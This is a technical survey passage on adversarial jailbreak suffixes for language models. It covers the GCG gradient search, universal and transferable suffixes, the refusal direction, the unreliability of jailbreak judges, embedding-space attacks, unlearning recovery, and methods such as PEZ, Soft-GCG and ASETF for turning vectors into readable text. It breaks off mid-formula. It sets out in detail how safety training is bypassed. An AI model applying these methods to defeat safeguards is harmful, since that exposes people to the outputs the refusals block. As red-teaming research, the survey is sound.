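# Adversarial suffixes for language models: transfer between models, translation into readable text, and cost

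## How a gradient search finds an adversarial suffix

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, found by computer search, that makes a language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse when the string is added to the end. It is one kind of jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safety training. Before 2023, people wrote and revised most jailbreaks by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated this work with an optimization procedure called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which has been the standard method and the usual point of comparison ever since. Its suffixes are mostly gibberish, yet some of them work on models that weren't used in the search. Much of the later research tries to explain why gibberish can transfer between models, to get the same effect with readable text, or to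 get it with less computation.

### Tokens, embeddings and refusal training

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model has a table called the embedding matrix, in which each token has a row of numbers called its embedding. The model uses the embeddings of the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

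Everything after the table lookup is smooth arithmetic, so we can use calculus to estimate how the output would change if an embedding moved slightly. The search is hard because the lookup itself is not smooth. A suffix must consist of whole tokens, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog".

Developers train chat models further so that they follow harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. After this training, a model is very likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with words such as "I'm sorry" and very unlikely to begin with words such as "Sure, here is". The software wraps the user's text in a chat template, fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The adversarial suffix sits inside the user's turn, right after the request.

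GCG needs white-box access to find a suffix, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. Anyone can do this with a downloadable model. Once the suffix is found, anyone can also paste it into a black-box system, where they see only the model's replies.

### The loss

Call the request $x$, the suffix $s$ and the opening that the attacker wants $y$, a short sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_H$. GCG looks for the suffix that minimizes

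$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y \mid x, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

If the model has a 5% probability of writing the whole opening, the loss is about 3.0. At 15% it is about 1.9, and at 100% it is zero.

Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of a compliant answer rather than a complete harmful answer for two reasons: a request has many acceptable answers, and a full answer to one request would be useless for any other. They expected that a model that had begun to comply would usually continue. The opening also has to restate the request ("Sure, here is how to..."), because if the target were only the word "Sure", the search could succeed with a suffix that tells the model to ignore the request and tell a joke instead.

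The loss is therefore an imperfect proxy for what the attacker wants, because a model can write the opening and then refuse the request. In *TROPT*, a software framework for comparing such searches, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) replaced the stock opening with the reply from a jailbroken copy of the target model. On Gemma 3 12B, this raised the suffixes' median score on 100 unseen requests by more than half, with the same search method.

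### One step of the search

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix, typically a row of exclamation marks, and changes one token per step. It uses the gradient to narrow down which replacements to try. Without it, finding the best single swap in a 20-token suffix, with a vocabulary of 32,000, would take about 640,000 runs of the model.

To get a gradient for a choice among tokens, GCG rewrites the table lookup. Picking row $v$ of the embedding matrix gives the same result as multiplying the matrix by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in place $v$ and zeros elsewhere, and multiplication, unlike lookup, has a derivative. By the chain rule, which *TAO-Attack* (2026) writes out, the derivative for putting token $v$ in position $i$ is

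$$g_{i,v} = \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L} \cdot e_v ,$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding now in position $i$ and $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. One backward pass through the model yields this number for every token in every position. The more negative it is, the more the swap should lower the loss, if the loss were a straight line.

The step then runs as follows, with the settings that Zou and colleagues used:

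1. For each of the 20 positions, list the 256 tokens with the most negative derivative. That gives 5,120 possible swaps.
2. Draw 512 of these swaps at random.
3. Run the model on each of the 512 altered suffixes and compute its exact loss.
4. Keep the altered suffix with the lowest loss, and begin the next step from it.

The search ran for 500 steps. It compares the candidates at each step only with one another, not with the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. The attacker has to send text rather than token numbers, and some token sequences, once turned into text, split back into different tokens. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that GCG drops such candidates unless every candidate has this problem.

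### A step with invented numbers

In a simple example, a vocabulary has five tokens with two-number embeddings, and the current suffix, "lamp but", has a loss of 3.0. The gradient of the loss is (−0.5, −0.4) at the first position and (−0.1, −0.4) at the second. The predicted change in loss from swapping a token is the dot product of the gradient at that position and the change in embedding. Replacing "lamp" with "river" changes the embedding by (3, 1), so the predicted change in loss is −1.5 − 0.4 = −1.9.

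| Token | Embedding | Predicted change, position 1 | Predicted change, position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | (1, 0) | current token | −0.5 |
| river | (4, 1) | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| seven | (1, 2) | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| but | (0, −1) | +0.9 | current token |
| copper | (2, 1) | −0.9 | −1.0 |

With a shortlist of two per position, "river" and "copper" qualify for the first position, "seven" and "river" for the second. Suppose the random draw takes three of these four swaps. The model now computes their real losses:

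| Swap | Predicted loss | Exact loss | Probability of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| river in position 1 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3% |
| copper in position 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 15% |
| seven in position 2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 8% |

The swap that the gradient ranks highest, "lamp" to "river", raises the loss, so GCG continues with "copper but". The move from "lamp" to "copper" points almost exactly down the slope. The move to "river" is less well aligned but more than twice as long, and it ranks higher because the linear estimate of the improvement grows with the length of the move. *TAO-Attack* identifies this as a general weakness of GCG's shortlist. The fourth swap, "river" in position 2, might have been better than the three that GCG tested.

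The same example shows how GCG differs from earlier attacks. HotFlip, a 2017 attack on text classifiers, relies on the gradient alone and would have picked "river". AutoPrompt, from 2020, checks candidates exactly, but only at one position chosen beforehand. If it had chosen the second position, "seven" would have been the best swap in our batch. GCG's only real novelty is to compare candidates from all positions. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat produce exact harmful strings, GCG succeeded on 57% of them and AutoPrompt on 3%, with the same number of candidates per step.

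### How much the gradient contributes

The gradient guides the search less than the method's name suggests. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) examined the gradient's shortlist of token swaps in a related task, finding text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B. Among the swaps that helped at all, high and low places on the shortlist were about equally common, so the gradient was a poor guide to whether a swap would help. It was a somewhat better guide to the rare large improvements, which clustered near the top.

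Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 search methods on four open models, with equal computing limits, and ranked them by the loss they reached. GCG's average rank was about 4.5, and HotFlip came last by a wide margin. RAL, which replaces the gradient with random numbers, ranked about 5, and its difference from GCG was not statistically significant. RAL also samples candidates differently from GCG, so a better test of the gradient is to compare RAL with PAL, which samples the same way as RAL but uses the real gradient. PAL ranked about 3, and the gap of two places is larger than the roughly 1.5 needed for significance. The gradient therefore helps, but most of the search's success comes from the exact scoring in step 3.

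### One suffix for many requests

A suffix found this way belongs to one request on one model. To get a universal suffix, which works on many requests, Zou and colleagues add up the losses. For requests $x_1, \dots, x_J$ with openings $y_1, \dots, y_J$, and models $m = 1, \dots, M$, the search minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{univ}}(s) = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{J} -\log p_m(y_j \mid x_j, s).$$

The search uses the same procedure for several requests. It scales each request's gradient so that no single request dominates, then sums the gradients to choose the shortlist. From each batch, it keeps the swap with the lowest total loss. It therefore tends to select tokens that help a little with every request over tokens that only suit the wording of one. Starting with one request and adding the next whenever the suffix succeeded on all the earlier ones worked better than starting with all of them.

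Adding gradients across models requires a shared tokenizer, because entry 500 must be the same token in each model's vocabulary. Zou and colleagues used Vicuna models of two sizes, and in one run also Guanaco models, all descended from Llama.

They optimized one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of the new requests for Vicuna 7B and 84% for Llama 2 7B Chat, both long since retired. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) calls success on a new request intra-model transfer and success on a new model inter-model transfer. Minimizing the summed loss trains the suffix for both, but only on the requests and models included in the sum. It was a surprise that some suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots that were not included.

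### Why the result is unreadable

The loss includes the probability of the opening given the suffix, but not the probability of the suffix itself. A string of broken words, brackets and Cyrillic fragments therefore scores the same as an English sentence if both make the opening equally likely. Since nearly all sequences of 20 tokens are nonsense, a search that doesn't select for meaningful text will nearly always end in nonsense.

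Perplexity puts a number on this. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$,

$$\text{PPL}(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right).$$

A text's perplexity is 10 if a model gives each token in turn a probability of one in ten, and 32,000 if the model gives 32,000 tokens equal probability at every step. Gibberish has higher perplexity than ordinary prose, which makes GCG's suffixes easy to detect. An attacker can add perplexity to the loss, and *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) does this with the weighted sum $(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$, but the search then has to reduce both the original loss and the perplexity term.

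The resulting suffixes can still contain meaningful phrases. One suffix in the original GCG paper included a nearly grammatical instruction to repeat the first sentence beginning with "Sure", which is close to what the loss rewards. Zou and colleagues had the impression that such phrases appeared more often when they optimized over several requests and models, but they did not count them.

### The refusal direction

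GCG works without any theory of why models refuse. Later explanations of suffixes rely on one, from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. As a model processes text, it carries a vector of activations for each token from layer to layer. Arditi and colleagues recorded these vectors for a set of harmful requests $H$ and a set of harmless ones $B$, with 128 in each, and took the difference of the averages:

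$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} a(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} a(x).$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation at a given layer and token of the chat template after the request. Each choice of layer and token gives a candidate direction, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best on further examples. In 13 open chat models, erasing this direction from the activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, giving as its reason that yoga can be dangerous.

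The dot product $a \cdot r$ measures how far an activation $a$ points along this direction, which indicates how close the model is to refusing. The word "single" in the paper's title is an overstatement. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. The safety-related directions were closer to one another than to those for other kinds, such as refusals for lack of ability. The average direction is still a usable summary for harmful requests.

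### What counts as success

The attack success rate looks like the simplest quantity of all. For a set of requests $D$, a model $M$ and a suffix $s$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} J\big(x, M(x, s)\big),$$

where the judge $J$ returns 1 if the reply complies with the request and 0 if not. With several attempts per request, researchers either average over the attempts or count a request as broken if any attempt works, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists both as current practice. The choice matters a great deal. An attack that works one time in ten, independently each time, scores 10% by the average and 65% by the best of ten.

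$J$ is the larger problem. Early studies used phrase matching, in which a program searches the reply for wordings such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts any reply without them as a success. This is free and always gives the same verdict on the same reply. But *JailbreakEval* (2024) documents that the phrase list varies from study to study, and a reply can avoid every listed phrase and still be incoherent, off-topic or useless. The alternative is to have a language model read the request and the reply and decide whether the attack succeeded.

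Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same GCG attacks by phrase matching and with GPT-4o as judge. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, the success rate was 93.3% by phrase matching and 62.6% by GPT-4o. On Llama 3.2 1B, it was 68.7% and 39.9%. Phrase matching failed completely on GPT-OSS 20B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, because the stock apologies rarely appeared. GPT-4o classified 4.0% of its replies as harmful.

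Differences in judges' error rates can produce gaps of this size. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 replies. Phrase matching and GPT-4 each missed 9.1% of the successes, but phrase matching counted 64.2% of the failures as successes, while GPT-4 counted 10.0%. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 requests out of 100. Both judges would find about 36 of those successes, but phrase matching would add 39 false ones and GPT-4 would add 6. For the same replies, a study using phrase matching would therefore report a 75% success rate, and one using GPT-4 would report 42%.

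The 64.2% is probably a bad case, because a third of the test set was harmless requests. An ordinary helpful answer to such a request contains no apology, so the phrase matcher counts it as a jailbreak. On another set of replies, described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the same matcher had a false positive rate of 23%. That rate would bring the 75% down to about 50%.

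Model judges are better on average, but their verdicts depend on which model is used and how it is instructed. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave 596 labelled replies to a classifier trained for the task and to three general chat models. For every 100 replies that people had called harmful, the classifier flagged about 117, some of them wrongly, while the strictest chat model found only 6 of the 100. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran five judging schemes on the same underlying model and still found clear differences. Schemes that split the verdict into smaller questions did best.

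*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for automated judges. In its audit, which used 6,642 human labels, four common judges did little better than chance on replies to attacks. This is partly because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. Ball and colleagues validated a Llama 3 70B judge on their own GCG experiments and found 98.65% agreement with humans. These results can both be right, since a judge's accuracy on one set of replies is a weak guide to its accuracy on another.

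The audit proposes multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. This removes false successes but does not account for successes the judge misses. The strictest judge in Gao's test missed 94 in 100 successes, and with a judge like that, the corrected rate would be further from the true rate than the reported one.

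## Experiments on continuous embeddings, and what is lost when they become words

GCG has to search by trying out token swaps because a suffix consists of whole tokens, but the model can process any vector of the right length, even if no token has that embedding. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can insert vectors directly and optimize them with plain gradient descent instead. Researchers call this an embedding-space attack.

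### Gradient descent on free vectors

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, introduced the attack with a short test on Llama 2 7B Chat. A longer study by largely the same group, *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), extended it to more models and a second use. The set-up and the loss are the same as in GCG, but the suffix is now a list of free vectors $e$, and each step changes all of them at once:

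$$e^{(t+1)} = e^{(t)} - \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_e \mathcal{L}(e^{(t)})\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every coordinate of every vector moves up or down by exactly $\alpha$, which was 0.001 in the 2024 experiments. The researchers compared five ways of taking the step and found this one the most stable. In the 2023 test, runs without the sign function needed about ten times as many steps. The vectors started as the embeddings of exclamation marks, with no limit on how far they could move.

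Unlike a GCG suffix, these vectors can be used only by an attacker who has the model's weights, because a chat window or commercial API accepts text and looks up the embeddings itself. The vectors also can't be reused on another model, because embeddings differ in length from model to model, and even when the lengths match, the same coordinates have different meanings.

The attack therefore threatens only models with downloadable weights. Schwinn and colleagues argue that it can still do a good deal of harm, since people can mass-produce disinformation or write malware without a commercial service. However, anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, so the attack has to be compared with fine-tuning as well as with GCG.

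### How well the attack works

The 2024 study used AdvBench, the 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG, and judged replies by phrase matching. Of the four models it attacked, Llama 2 7B Chat is the most informative. (Mistral 7B v0.1 is a base model without chat training, and LlamaGuard is a classifier for unsafe text.) The success rates on Llama 2, in percent, depend heavily on what counts as an attempt:

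| Test on Llama 2 7B Chat | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vectors per request, first reply with the wanted opening | 53.8 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| Separate vectors per request, any reply during the search | 89.4 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Universal vectors on unseen requests, end of the search | 89.7 | 89.0 | 66.9 |
| Universal vectors on unseen requests, any reply during the search | 98.5 | 100 | 99.0 |

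The search ran for 200 steps, with a reply sampled at every tenth step, so "any reply" gives each request 20 chances. The first row is the fairest comparison with GCG. There, 20 vectors reached 68.5%, while Zou and colleagues had reported 56% for GCG on the same model. The universal vectors were optimized on 130 requests and tested on the other 390. Using more of them made the final result worse. This looks like overfitting, and vectors from earlier in the search did better than the final ones.

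The larger difference from GCG is in the amount of computation. The embedding attack produced the target opening after about nine steps on average, by which point no coordinate had moved by more than 0.009. A full GCG run scores 256,000 candidate suffixes. Schwinn and colleagues estimate that the embedding attack is four orders of magnitude more efficient, though they took their figure for GCG from the literature and did not time the two side by side.

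Fine-tuning did almost as well. After 50 training steps on 100 harmful conversations, Llama 2 complied with 88.8% of the 390 unseen requests. Universal vectors matched that after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90, with a quarter of the memory. Training them also required only requests and openings, with no harmful text. Since the fine-tuning run stopped at 50 steps, the comparison is better evidence about the resources each method needs than about which can reach a higher compliance rate.

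Stricter judging lowers all these success rates. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, reran the attack on AdvBench and counted a reply as a success only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged it harmful. The appended vectors succeeded on 49% of requests for Llama 2 7B, 46% for Vicuna 7B, and 18% for each of two newer models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Phrase matching would have put the Llama 3.2 rate at 83%. GCG reached 38%, 29%, 8% and 23% on the same four models, so the vectors did better on all but Llama 3.2, though by much less than the near-perfect rates of 2024 suggest.

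Phrase matching can also count a successful attack as a refusal. On Mistral, universal vectors of every length peaked at a 97.7% success rate, which leaves 12 failures among the 520 requests, and Schwinn and colleagues list 12 requests that never succeeded. Eleven mention "illegal" drugs and the twelfth asks how to evade taxes "legally". Li and colleagues point out that phrase lists often include words about legality as signs of refusal, so the matcher probably rejected these replies because they repeated those words from the request.

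### Facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten

*Soft Prompt Threats* also uses the attack to test unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Developers usually check unlearning by asking the model questions. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that Microsoft had trained to forget Harry Potter. They had GPT-4 write 55 questions with short answers and, for each one, an affirmative opening that did not contain the answer, and they checked these by hand. The ordinary Llama 2 answered 19 questions correctly, and the unlearned model answered 2. When asked for Harry's two best friends, for example, the unlearned model named Sarah and Tom, but under attack it named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger.

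The best version of the attack used a single universal vector and read out text from the model's intermediate layers as well as the last one. It recovered 17 answers, nearly as many as the ordinary model had given, compared with 14 when it read only the last layer.

These totals overstate the attack's advantage, because a question counted as recovered if the right answer appeared at any of 100 steps, while the ordinary model had one try. In the study's control, sampling 100 random replies per question from the unlearned model, with no attack, recovered 27.8% of the answers, against 30.9% for the best attack. But only 3.6% of the sampled replies were right, compared with 9.7% of replies in which the attack had triggered the affirmative opening. The free vectors do make the forgotten facts easier to reach, but asking the model repeatedly could also recover much of the knowledge.

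On TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts that a model first learns and then unlearns, the attack raised the word overlap with the correct answers from under 0.3 to about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers again counted the best of many replies.

### The projection gap

To use the result on a model that accepts only text, an attacker has to turn the vectors into tokens. The obvious way is projection, which replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. If $e^*$ is the optimized suffix, the projection gap is

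$$\mathcal{L}\big(\operatorname{Proj}(e^*)\big) - \mathcal{L}(e^*),$$

the rise in the loss when tokens take the place of the vectors. Every suffix of real tokens is also a point in the continuous space, so the best free vectors must be at least as good as the best tokens. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, uses free vectors for this reason, as an upper bound on what a text suffix could achieve. The bound gives no assurance that good tokens lie anywhere near good vectors.

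Take a vocabulary of two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose gradient descent ends at (0.6, 0.5), and the attack works anywhere within 0.2 of that point. The distance to the first token is

$$\sqrt{(1-0.6)^2 + (0-0.5)^2} = \sqrt{0.41} \approx 0.64,$$

and the distance to the second is 0.78. Projection therefore picks the first token, which is more than three times as far away as the attack can tolerate. Further optimization doesn't help, because the loss at (0.6, 0.5) is already low and contains no term for the distance to a token. A real model has thousands of dimensions and at most a few hundred thousand tokens, so nearly all of the space is far from any of them, and a 20-vector suffix has to survive projection at 20 positions at once.

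Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, examined the gap most closely, though their attack had a different goal. It aimed to keep a reasoning model from ever finishing the working it writes out before it answers. They optimized a single vector, placed before a maths problem, to make words such as "Wait" and "But" more likely after each sentence. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the attack worked on all 50 problems. The model wrote until it hit the 4,000-token limit, whereas it had needed 921 tokens on average without the attack. When they projected the vector to the nearest token, the loss returned to about its level before optimization.

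To find out why, they tested whether any small change to the vector would ruin it. They trained two vectors separately and measured the loss along the straight line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so small shifts did no harm. But when they projected the points along that line to tokens, the loss was high everywhere. The shift to the nearest token was too large, as in the example with two tokens.

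Adding random noise to the vector at every training step might enlarge the tolerated region, since the vector has to keep working when disturbed. Zhang and colleagues tried this, and training still succeeded with a noise level of 0.2, ten times the typical spread of the model's own embeddings. Projection still ruined the attack, because random noise in thousands of dimensions points in no particular direction, while projection removes precisely what the optimizer has added.

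They also projected the vector to a token every 300 steps and resumed training from there. The loss jumped each time, recovered, and jumped just as high at the next projection. Using other distance measures didn't help either.

The paper eventually abandons the search for tokens and overwrites the embedding of an existing token with its vector. Its headline success rate of 100% on four models depends on this tampering, so the result applies to someone who distributes a doctored model and doesn't help an attacker who can only enter text. The experiments on the gap between vectors and tokens are narrower than the general claim, since they mostly concern one vector on one model, and a longer suffix might offer more ways to compensate for a bad token.

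### What the nearest words reveal

Even if the nearest tokens don't reproduce the effect, one might hope that they describe it, as the nearest words to an optimized vector could hint at what the model responds to. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested this hope on GPT-2 and found little to support it. They optimized continuous prompts, lists of free vectors placed alongside the input, for five classification tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. To the task loss they added a penalty for distance from a text $t$ of their own choosing:

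$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - E(t)\rVert^2}{L},$$

where $p$ is the continuous prompt, $E(t)$ holds the embeddings of the chosen text and $L$ is its length in tokens. They used 62 texts that had nothing to do with the tasks, 32 of them instructions for other tasks and the rest random sentences and snippets from a large corpus. On average, the prompts projected back to the chosen text with about 94% of the words intact and lost less than 2% of their accuracy. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89% accuracy while its nearest words were, exactly, an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Another rated film reviews while projecting to a line of C++ code.

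The researchers then repeated the experiment with accurate descriptions of the tasks as the chosen texts. If the nearest words were related to a prompt's function, these descriptions should have reduced accuracy less than the irrelevant texts did. They reduced it by an average of 1.6%, compared with 1.5% for the irrelevant texts.

The explanation is partly geometric. Each token's region of the space is all the points closer to it than to any other token. In the two-token example, the region of (1, 0) is everything below the diagonal, so the distant points (0.6, 0.5) and (0.9, −3) both decode to the same token. A region contains infinitely many points, and because the vectors enter before the first layer, a deep network can turn small differences between them into very different outputs. Consistent with this, the loss of accuracy shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.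 Very short prompts were an exception, as the researchers could not get both accuracy and a close match to the text with only four tokens.

Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for misleading prompts, starting from the chosen text. They showed that many such prompts exist, but not how often ordinary optimization produces one. Whatever the frequency, the words nearest to a vector give an attacker or auditor no evidence of what it does.

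### Attacks that decode to the original request

Prompt Embedding Optimization, an attack by Li and colleagues, shows the same thing with jailbreaks. Rather than appending anything, it uses gradient descent to change the embeddings of the request itself, with a small penalty on the distance from their original values. The replies mostly still addressed the original request, and on all four models the altered embeddings projected back to exactly the original text.

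When both judges had to agree, the attack succeeded on 72% to 79% of AdvBench requests and 38% to 50% of those in HarmBench, a second set of harmful requests. It beat GCG and the appended vectors of Schwinn and colleagues on every model in both sets. Part of this lead comes from retries, since after a refusal the attack made up to three more attempts, each with a longer target that added the beginnings of a structured answer. The paper breaks results down by attempt only for phrase matching. By that measure, the first attempt alone did worse than the appended vectors on three of the four models on AdvBench. On Llama 2, the first attempt succeeded on 22% of requests and the appended vectors on 41%, while all four attempts together reached 60%.

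Li and colleagues argue that the unchanged text makes the attack stealthier. This benefit is limited, because anyone who can insert the vectors already controls the model and has few people to hide the attack from. More interestingly, projection loses the whole attack here, because the tokens nearest to the vectors are exactly the request that the model refuses.

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) offers independent support from a method that shifts a prompt's embeddings to make a model's continuation less toxic. The method estimates the direction of the shift by adding random noise to the embeddings and scoring the resulting text. With GPT-2 Large, on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in three tries fell from 64% to 0.3%. In every trial, on every model, the shifted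 embeddings still decoded to the original prompt. The shifts needed to change a model's behaviour are evidently often too small to change which token an embedding decodes to, which also fits the nine tiny steps that sufficed for Schwinn and colleagues.

### Projecting at every step

Instead of projecting only at the end, the optimizer could take the tokens into account from the start. Some earlier methods took a gradient step, projected to the nearest tokens and continued from there, but they tended to get stuck. Suppose the suffix is at (1, 0) and the gradient step is (−0.21, 0.21), towards the other token. The result, (0.79, 0.21), is still closest to (1, 0), so projection undoes this step and then the next one.

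Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this with a method called PEZ, which borrows an idea from the training of neural networks with rounded weights. PEZ keeps two versions of the suffix. A continuous version $P$ accumulates all the changes, and its projection is what the model processes:

1. Project $P$ to the nearest tokens, $P' = \operatorname{Proj}(P)$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at $P'$.
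3. Apply that gradient to $P$, so that $P \leftarrow P - \gamma \nabla \mathcal{L}(P')$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.

In the example, $P$ moves to (0.79, 0.21), then to (0.58, 0.42), then to (0.37, 0.63), where the nearest token changes to (0, 1). Moves too small to change the nearest token add up until it changes. Because the model only processes real tokens, the last projection doesn't make the result worse. The last text isn't guaranteed to be the best, though. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) ran PEZ for 3,000 steps and kept the best text from the whole run.

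Wen and colleagues developed PEZ mainly for images. They searched for eight tokens that matched a picture according to CLIP, a model that scores how well text and images fit together, and gave the tokens to the image generator Stable Diffusion. On one set of pictures, the similarity between the original and the new image was 0.70 for PEZ and 0.41 for free vectors optimized for the same purpose. The free vectors scored lower even though CLIP and the generator shared a text encoder, which gave the vectors the same meaning in both. Apparently, vectors fitted closely to one use work poorly in another, and restricting the search to real tokens reduces the problem.

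PEZ has been less useful for jailbreaks. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) report in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* that it underperformed in their tests, but they give no figures. The results on GCG suggest that PEZ does worse because it uses the gradient at one point to choose a jump to a distant token and never compares the exact losses of several candidates, the step responsible for most of GCG's success.

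The search can also work without gradients. In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) let an optimizer propose vectors, projected each proposal to tokens, and scored only the output that the tokens produced. This requires no access to the weights, and nothing is lost in a later conversion to tokens because the scores already reflect it. However, they allowed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to find prompts with just four free tokens for an image generator.

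### Mixtures that harden into tokens

Soft-GCG, the method that Cakar and colleagues propose, closes the gap gradually. At each position of the suffix it keeps a score $\phi_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary and gives the model a weighted average of all the embeddings:

$$w_v = \frac{\exp\big((\phi_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\phi_u + g_u)/\tau\big)}, \qquad e = \sum_v w_v\, e_v .$$

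This formula for the weights is called the Gumbel-Softmax. The $g_v$ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, which keep the search from settling too early. The formula is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust the scores directly. When the temperature $\tau$ is high, many tokens contribute to the average, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest score. In one version, $\tau$ falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.1 over the run. At the end, Soft-GCG picks the highest-scoring token at each position.

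To see the effect, return to the two tokens and leave out the random numbers. Let the scores be such that the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, and keep them fixed while the temperature falls:

| Temperature | Weight on (1, 0) | Mixture | Distance from (0.6, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.55 | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | (0.69, 0.31) | 0.21 |
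| 0.1 | 0.98 | (0.98, 0.02) | 0.62 |

The attack tolerates a distance of 0.2, so it stops working just before the temperature reaches 0.5. With only two tokens it cannot recover, because neither lies in the region where the attack works. In a real search, the scores keep changing as the temperature falls. When hardening starts to weaken the attack, the loss rises, and the gradient can shift weight to other tokens while the weights are still free to move. Projection at the end of an ordinary run does not allow this adjustment.

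On Llama 2 7B Chat, Soft-GCG alone matched or beat GCG in a small fraction of the time. Replacing some of the soft steps with GCG steps made the results worse, although Cakar and colleagues had expected to need GCG to finish the optimization on real tokens. They take this as evidence that lowering the temperature during optimization can overcome the projection gap.

On the newer Gemma 3 models, the success rate fell steeply with size:

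| Gemma 3 model | Success rate by phrase matching |
|---|---|
| 270M | 100% |
| 1B | 57.7% |
| 4B | 33.6% |
| 12B | 0% |

The 100% is meaningless as a jailbreak rate, because the smallest model became incoherent, and the phrase matching counts a reply without apologies as a success. The zero may mean that larger models resist such suffixes better, or that the runs were too short, since Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens gives a 20-token suffix more than five million scores to optimize. The middle figures depend on the same phrase matching, which was very lenient in this paper's other experiments. On a separate set of harmful requests to Llama 2 with no suffix, it counted 39% of the replies as successes, while a classifier trained to recognize harmful answers counted none.

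## A translator trained to turn suffix embeddings into text

PEZ and Soft-GCG convert embeddings back to real tokens during the search. In *From Noise to Clarity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead finish the search first, then pass the resulting embeddings to a second language model that they trained to turn embeddings into readable text. They call the method the Adversarial Suffix Embedding Translation Framework (ASETF). The idea is that text with nearly the same embeddings as the suffix should have nearly the same effect on the target model, while reading like ordinary English.

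The method has two versions, which find the suffix differently and give the translator different problems to solve. In the earlier version, GCG finds a suffix of real tokens, and the translator receives their embeddings. *ASETF* (2024), the version published at EMNLP in November, replaces GCG with gradient descent on free vectors, because a GCG search takes more than 100,000 runs of the model.

### Keeping free vectors near the vocabulary

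To narrow the projection gap, the free-vector version adds a second term to the loss, which pulls the vectors towards the token embeddings:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log p(y \mid x, \phi) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{MMD}}(\phi, E),$$

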